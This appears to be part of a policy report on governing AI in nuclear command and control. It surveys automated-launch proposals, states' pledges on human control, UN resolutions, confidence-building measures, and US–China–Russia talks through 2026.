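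The proposal addresses a real weakness of launch on warning, but it makes the warning system's errors far more dangerous. Perimetr would act only after nuclear explosions and a broken link to the leadership. A system built to launch before incoming missiles land would have to act when a false alarm is hardest to rule out. The case for such a system is also weaker for a state with submarines at sea, because they can retaliate later. Boulanin and colleagues treated the proposal as an exception to the general agreement among nuclear experts that machine learning should not be used in nuclear command and control.

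Another argument is that automation makes threats more believable. Carrying out a nuclear threat against a nuclear-armed rival invites destruction in return, so the rival may assume the threat is a bluff. The strategist Thomas Schelling compared the problem to two climbers tied together. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but one can move closer to the edge and raise the danger for both until the other gives in. A leader who hands the launch decision to a computer similarly makes the threat more believable, because the prospect of retaliation will not stop the computer from launching.

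In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested this idea in three preregistered survey experiments, one with British members of Parliament and two with representative samples of the British public. Respondents read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia in which Russia warned NATO countries not to take certain military actions to help Estonia. The researchers randomly varied whether the warning was an ambiguous threat that did not mention nuclear use, an explicit threat to use nuclear weapons through an automated system, or an explicit threat to use them by ordinary means. They then measured how likely respondents thought nuclear use would be if NATO crossed the line, and how willing they were to give in.

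Explicit nuclear threats, automated or not, were more credible and effective than ambiguous ones. The evidence that automation made explicit threats more credible or effective was weaker. All three experiments found some, but the results were inconsistent. Members of the public thought automation made accidental nuclear use more likely, while the members of Parliament did not.

Compared with an ambiguous threat, an automated threat made the public see the country making it as more dangerous, support higher military spending and show less support for nuclear disarmament. The automated threat was also explicit, so this comparison does not show how much of the reaction was due to automation.

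The experiments measured reactions to an imaginary crisis, and people might behave differently in a real one. They also tested whether Russia could use automation to protect an invasion, which differs from deterring an attack on Russia. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend automated launch, but they worry that a state might adopt it for bargaining power despite the danger.

Even without verification, a ban on automated nuclear launch would make it harder for a government to use such a system for coercion. The threat can frighten a rival only if the rival knows about it, so the government would have to reveal that it was breaking the ban. The ban would do much less about a secret system meant to reassure its owner, as Perimetr was until the end of the cold war.

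### What nuclear-armed states have pledged

Several governments have made public commitments since 2020, but none has accepted a binding ban. Su and colleagues document much of this record by comparing official statements and policy papers. They cite, among other texts, the Blueprint for Action from the 2024 Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, one of a series of international meetings.

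| State | Public position on human control of nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| United States | Joint paper with Britain and France in 2022; "human in the loop" policy in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review; statement with China in 2024; endorsed the Blueprint |
| Britain and France | Joint paper with the United States in 2022; endorsed the Blueprint |
| China | Statement with the United States in 2024 |
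| Pakistan | Endorsed the Blueprint, which supports human control and involvement in nuclear decisions |
| Russia | No clear official position on AI and nuclear weapons |
| India | No clear official position on AI; only a political council may authorise nuclear use |
| Israel | No clear official position |
| North Korea | No clear official position on AI; a 2022 law provides for an automatic strike if an attack endangers nuclear command and control |

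The commitments differ in scope. The United States, Britain and France submitted their joint paper to the 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It covers actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, so it also applies to the information that leaders receive. On 16 November 2024 presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed only that people should control "the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement would allow a machine to produce the warning and recommend the response, as long as a person made the decision. It still matters because it is the only commitment that two rival nuclear powers have made together. All the American commitments date from Biden's presidency, and a later administration could drop them.

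Russia has come close to the principle of human control without pledging to follow it. In December 2024 the commander of its Strategic Rocket Forces said that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", because his forces had not fully studied the AI they were introducing. That judgement is about today's technology and could change. North Korea's law does not specify whether "automatic" means a launch by a machine or by officers following standing orders.

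States without nuclear weapons have pressed for more at the United Nations. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a non-binding resolution, demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming that AI in these systems will not start a launch decision on its own. The General Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions.

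Mennesson and Harjani (2026) report in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that all the nuclear weapons states abstained or voted against the resolution. Some of them rejected a text that resembled their own policy. One likely reason is that the resolution goes further than most of their pledges. It covers entire command systems, asks governments to publish how they apply the principle, and begins by calling the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use.

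The American vote also reflected a wider dislike of international rules on AI. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the United States voted against the nuclear resolution in committee in November 2025. It also objected to a companion resolution on military AI, calling it a step towards "centralized control over a critical technology", though the resolution only arranged further informal talks. The General Assembly voted 167 to 5 for the companion resolution, according to a United Nations account, with the United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea among those against.

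The Assembly put the nuclear question on the agenda of its 2026 session. On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control, according to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference. The appeal adds to the political pressure on these states but places no new obligation on them.

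### Agreement on the phrase, disagreement on its meaning

In October 2025, Su and colleagues concluded that states broadly agree on human control but have not defined which actions only people may take. Some states may mean a human "in the loop", who must approve an action, while others may mean a human "on the loop", who watches a machine act and can stop it. A person on the loop with only minutes or seconds to decide could have no real chance to intervene.

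Governments define nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) differently. In China, the term refers mainly to the software and applications used in technical command systems. The American definition covers the infrastructure for threat awareness, planning, decision making and directing forces. Two governments could therefore both promise human control over NC3 but mean different equipment.

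The talks on conventional autonomous weapons show how hard it would be to agree on a definition of human control. Britain holds that human involvement should vary with the weapon and the situation, and the United States prefers to speak of "appropriate levels of human judgment". Russia considers it inappropriate to discuss "meaningful" control or degrees of human involvement. A nuclear agreement would face the same dispute over wording, although these positions do not determine nuclear policy and the American standard for nuclear weapons is stricter.

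Some states without nuclear weapons also object to the principle. In private meetings, their officials have worried that a promise of human control could make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate. Su and colleagues report that these officials' objections led the United States to leave the principle out of the updated version of its 2023 political declaration on military AI. A state can answer this concern by presenting human control as a safeguard until disarmament, as the 2025 UN resolution does, though that wording has not persuaded the nuclear powers.

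The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that security agreements must now turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. A 2024 UN report on autonomous weapons suggests what these might involve. It says an operator needs, among other things, enough information about the system and its surroundings, and the power to limit or change its task or switch it off. The 2020 proposals for nuclear warning are more specific and include separate systems, differently trained algorithms and trials of the operators themselves. Without such requirements, a government could satisfy the wording of the US–China statement by having one officer rely on a single screen, with no second source to check it against.

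## Transparency, cooperation and agreed limits

A government can keep people in charge of its nuclear weapons and still fail to convince its rivals of this. Boulanin and colleagues therefore also recommend measures between states, especially confidence-building measures (CBMs) such as disclosure, notification and dialogue, which reduce mistrust and misunderstanding.

The preference for confidence-building measures (CBMs) is practical. A treaty carries the most authority, but states may need years or even decades to negotiate it, and they may settle for the weakest terms that everyone can accept. A government acting alone can move quickly, but its rivals may not follow, and it can undo the step just as easily. CBMs agreed between states commit more than one side, and they are easier to agree on than a treaty because they need not be legally binding.

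AI also makes treaties unusually hard to verify. Inspectors enforcing the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles had to distinguish the SS-20, which the treaty banned, from the SS-25, which it allowed. The two missiles looked the same from outside, so the inspectors measured the neutrons each gave off. As *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* explains, nobody has a comparable physical test for AI. A state cannot tell whether a rival's air defences use hand-written rules or machine learning unless the rival reveals it. Confidence-building measures rely on information from the system's owner, so they work only if others believe that information.

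### Three tiers of disclosure

Boulanin and colleagues sort the information that states could release into three tiers:

1. **AI in general.** A state publishes its national AI policy, or its guidance on testing AI and protecting it from cyberattack.
2. **Military AI.** A state publishes a doctrine on how its armed forces will and will not use AI, and names a contact point for foreign officials. It could also describe its research in general terms, as the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, does on its website.
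3. **AI and nuclear forces.** A state explains how AI fits into its nuclear modernisation and what limits it has set, such as how people control AI in early warning.

SIPRI models the second tier on the US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, which includes measures to prevent loss of control, system failure and cyberattack. With contact points, foreign officials would know whom to call, which may otherwise be unclear because several ministries usually share responsibility for military AI.

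The third tier matters most for strategic stability and is also the most sensitive. Other governments can learn little from a state's national AI strategy about whether that state could find a rival's submarines.

States could also give notice of harmless activities that a rival might misread, such as exercises, tests and seabed exploration. Suppose a navy plans to exercise several unmanned underwater vehicles near a rival's coast. A week beforehand, it tells the rival the dates, the area and the number of vehicles, and that they are unarmed. During the exercise, the rival's sensors detect an unknown object in that area. Before raising the alert level, its officers can call the contact point to check whether the object is one of the vehicles. If they leave their forces at normal readiness, the first navy sees no change that it might mistake for preparation to attack.

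Such a notice would have helped less with the ally's lost surveillance drone in the Murmansk scenario, because navies do not announce spying missions. A rule requiring states and their allies to report any lost vehicle would suit that case better. A state could also use an announced exercise to hide a real operation, so its rival would have to keep watching.

### False, revealing and alarming disclosures

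A state can publish a reassuring policy and ignore it. The 2020 report notes that states could back some CBMs with verification, but this is hardest for software. *AI and International Stability* (2021), a study by the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, deals with the problem more directly. It warns that statements at odds with a state's conduct are unconvincing and can weaken the norm they claim to support, and it recommends backing them with action, such as heavy investment in testing. It also argues that cheating on a pledge of human control would do the other parties little harm, since most would sign only if they already followed the rule. But a state that gave up a useful weapon in return for a false promise would be much worse off.

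Disclosure can also expose weaknesses. The 2020 proposals limit this danger by mainly covering policies, procedures and general plans. CNAS makes the same distinction for testing and compares it with American legal reviews of new weapons. The United States encourages other countries to hold such reviews but does not share its reviews of particular weapons.

Even general advice could help a rival test its AI better and so field more effective weapons. CNAS leaves states to weigh that risk against the danger of a rival's unsafe AI. Which is greater depends on the system. A more reliable Russian early-warning system would make the United States safer, because a false alarm could lead to an attack on American cities, but a more reliable Russian system for finding submarines would make it less safe.

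Honest disclosure can also cause alarm. The American technology plan of 2014 was public, and it led Russian analysts to discuss building more nuclear weapons. The 2020 report recommends that states publish the uses of AI they rule out as well as those they intend, but this only partly solves the problem. Private talks between armed forces may work better for sensitive subjects. CNAS points out that in such talks officers can address one audience, answer questions and feel less pressure to look strong at home.

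### Expert talks and joint research

Boulanin and colleagues envisage three forms of dialogue, which diplomats call tracks. In track 2, academics and other experts discuss a problem without committing their governments. Track 1.5 adds officials, who help turn the experts' ideas into workable policy. In track 1, governments negotiate and agree on measures.

Informal talks can reveal warnings that published doctrine leaves unclear. At a track 1.5 meeting in 2015, a Chinese military expert said that if Japan intercepted a Chinese ballistic missile on behalf of the United States, China would consider it an act of war. An American planner could learn that an ally's missile defences might widen a crisis. But the expert's view did not bind Beijing, and informal talks can only help governments prepare for official commitments.

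Joint research is the other main form of cooperation. The authors want nuclear-armed states to develop testing methods that could certify an AI system as safe, since none of them gains from a rival's accident. They also suggest joint work on keeping some kinds of AI away from terrorists and on using AI to verify arms control. A less likely project is a system that would let underwater vehicles identify themselves as friend or foe. It could prevent a misreading like the one near Murmansk, but a vehicle that identifies itself also gives away its position.

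Civilian research is easier to share. CNAS compares sharing it to the Apollo–Soyuz space mission of 1975, in which American and Soviet scientists cooperated during the cold war. States have much less room to cooperate on nuclear systems. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a March 2025 SIPRI paper by Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, notes that obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty limit joint work on the safety of AI in nuclear weapons. Researchers could still share general testing methods, which each state could apply in secret.

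### No-first-use and lower alert levels

Some remedies do not concern AI. Boulanin and colleagues considered universal no-first-use policies one of the most effective ways to prevent nuclear escalation, but in 2020 only China and India had such a policy. If American commanders detected an armed Chinese drone, for example, they would be unlikely to take it for a nuclear attack, partly because China had promised not to use nuclear weapons first.

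Some workshop participants, notably from Russia and the United States, did not agree that a universal no-first-use pledge would be good for stability. The report described Russia, the United States, Britain and France as highly unlikely to adopt one. US allies in Europe and East Asia rely on US nuclear protection, and their views constrain US policy. Official and unofficial statements from China and India had also raised doubts about how long their own pledges would last. A no-first-use policy is only a promise and does not change how ready the weapons are for use.

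Lowering alert levels so that a state cannot launch within minutes gives its leaders time to find out whether an AI system has raised a false alarm. In 2020 China, India and Pakistan reportedly stored warheads separately from missiles and aircraft, and would have needed at least a few days to launch. This was changing as they developed nuclear-armed submarines. The authors wanted Russia and the United States to take their weapons off high alert but thought this unrealistic at the time. Lowering alert levels also carries a risk, because a state that returns its weapons to alert during a crisis may appear to be preparing an attack.

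Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) renews both ideas. It calls on the major nuclear powers to move away from prompt retaliation and to agree that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack.

### Limits on place, time and mission

Participants in SIPRI's workshops generally thought a new arms control agreement on AI would be premature. The discussion had barely begun, and the non-proliferation regime already had other difficult problems. Most also thought it neither feasible nor desirable to restrict the development of military AI in general, because the technology changes quickly and has so many uses. Apart from a ban on automated nuclear command and control, Boulanin and colleagues therefore looked mainly at limits on use:

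- **Place:** no autonomous surveillance vehicles in certain areas.
- **Time:** a maximum period for which such vehicles may operate.
- **Mission:** no AI-enabled cyberattacks on nuclear command and control, and no influence operations using deepfakes.

Limits on behaviour are easier to verify than limits on software because, as CNAS observes, other countries can watch what an autonomous vehicle does even though they cannot inspect its code. Verification works best for surface ships and aircraft. Underwater, a navy might never detect a vehicle in a forbidden area, and it would have to follow the vehicle throughout its patrol to enforce a time limit. A ban on certain cyberattacks would be harder still to enforce, since the victim would have to work out who was responsible and whether they had used AI.

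Geographical limits would help most in disputed waters, but they are also hardest to agree on there, because a government may fear that keeping its vehicles out would weaken its territorial claim. CNAS suggests starting in places where the parties accept that a dispute exists and already have rules for avoiding clashes.

The model for such rules is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which regulated dangerous manoeuvres by American and Soviet warships and provided for regular consultation. CNAS proposes a similar agreement for autonomous vehicles. One possible rule is that they never fire unless fired upon.

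Agreements of this kind have a mixed record. The United States and China signed accords on air and sea encounters in 1998 and 2014, yet incidents continued. Border agreements between China and India did not prevent deadly clashes in 2020, but both sides mostly avoided firearms, as the agreements required. Rules of behaviour may therefore limit a confrontation even when they fail to prevent it.

States are already developing some of the uses of AI that such limits might cover. In their October 2025 report, Su and colleagues cite a plan by Australia, Britain and the United States to test AI on sonar data to help track Chinese submarines. A ban on tracking nuclear-armed submarines with AI would require these governments to give up a military advantage, whereas rules for safe encounters would not.

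### Choosing a forum

Boulanin and colleagues concluded that the only suitable UN disarmament body was the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and international security. It can set up groups of government experts and draft resolutions, which are not binding but help to set norms. Review meetings of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, covered too many subjects, and the diplomats there might lack technical expertise. The Conference on Disarmament works by consensus and had achieved nothing substantial for two decades. The Disarmament Commission had generally failed to agree on recommendations since 2000, although it did adopt some on confidence-building measures for conventional weapons in 2017.

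SIPRI's doubts about the treaty reviews were justified. According to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), the 2026 review conference ended without agreement on a final document. But SIPRI had too much confidence in the First Committee, which it described as a consensus-building body. The committee can also approve a text by majority vote, and the 2025 resolution on AI in nuclear command passed without support from the nuclear-armed states. The committee cannot make nuclear-armed rivals bargain with each other, although its votes can show what most countries want.

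SIPRI's later advice on forums is inconsistent. In March 2025, Su and colleagues wrote that a separate forum on AI and nuclear weapons could be a valuable step. By October, Su and colleagues considered such a forum unrealistic because relations between nuclear-armed states were so poor. They preferred bilateral talks and existing meetings, including an informal American initiative on nuclear disarmament involving officials from more than 40 states. They also suggested a UN study to collect governments' views on the main risks. The October advice is more convincing, since a new forum would not remove the distrust that has blocked progress in the old ones.

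### Fail-safe reviews

A state can reduce some risks without any agreement. One way is a fail-safe review, in which independent experts examine a country's nuclear weapons and related systems for ways that accident, misunderstanding or unauthorised action could lead to the weapons' use. The United States began one in 2022. In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative called for every nuclear-armed state to conduct new reviews that take AI into account.

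Its main argument is that AI undermines assumptions behind earlier reviews. Reviewers could assume that systems would behave largely as designed, that engineers could test them adequately, and that human judgement would remain central. AI is now entering intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support, where it can shape what leaders believe before they make a decision. The people who build advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators do not understand the models.

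The 2020 recommendations include testing individual systems but not a periodic review of the whole nuclear enterprise, which the proposal would add. It also supports disclosure, because a government cannot explain where it uses AI in its nuclear forces unless it knows. However, a secret review would do little to reassure a rival. Reviewers would also need access to classified systems and enough independence to criticise them.

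Arms Control Today suggests that nuclear-armed states should also hold technical talks on automatic "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. A fail-safe review could identify where a state needs firebreaks.

### What states have adopted

By late 2026 states had published far more about military AI in general than about AI in their nuclear forces. China issued a position paper on military AI in 2021, and in 2023 the United States opened a political declaration to other states. By November 2024, 58 states had endorsed it. More than 60 states, not including China, endorsed the Blueprint for Action from the 2024 summit on responsible military AI. None of these texts is legally binding.

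In March 2025 Su and colleagues compared the measures in five such texts and found large gaps:

| Text | Continuous monitoring of AI systems | Attacks on AI systems | Spread of military AI to dangerous users |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's position paper, 2021 | No | No | Yes |
| Call to Action from the first summit, 2023 | No | No | No |
| US-led political declaration, 2023 | Yes | No | No |
| Blueprint for Action, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
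| UN General Assembly resolution on military AI, 2024 | No | No | Yes |

"No" means that Su and colleagues found no explicit measure, although some texts indirectly address attacks through rules on protecting data. The omission matters for nuclear forces because an enemy could corrupt the data that a warning system learns from. Su and colleagues also found no framework devoted to AI in nuclear weapons. They recommended combining general principles with rules for particular systems, which states would update as the technology changed. As a first step, they suggested extending the commitment to human control over nuclear decisions to all nuclear-armed states. These states could also tell one another which nuclear-related systems they would most worry about having advanced AI.

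The United States and China have made the most progress in official talks. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (17 September 2026) reported on an expert dialogue that helps inform official discussions. The experts urged both governments to prepare for an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network, which could leave leaders only minutes to decide whether the other side had attacked.

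About a week later, after President Xi Jinping visited Washington, the two governments announced a regular AI dialogue and agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements. The White House statement uses "Super Intelligence", its official term for AI, while the Chinese text uses "AI". *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) says that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The measures the governments announced did not limit any use of AI.

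In November Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen that people must stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. This carried the principle of the 2024 US–China statement beyond Joe Biden's presidency. But neither side explained how it would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

New START, which the United States and Russia had extended in 2021, expired in February 2026 without a successor. According to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), Moscow had offered to keep the treaty's main limits for a time, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. On 28 September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday", as DeCamp (2026) reports in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*.

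The leaders of all three countries met in Shenzhen in November. According to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, they agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks and reaffirmed that nuclear war "must never be fought". That statement does not limit any weapon or use of AI.

Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks AI may now offer more room for nuclear cooperation than traditional arms control does. The US–China talks give this view some support, but the new channel covers AI incidents in general and does not include Russia.
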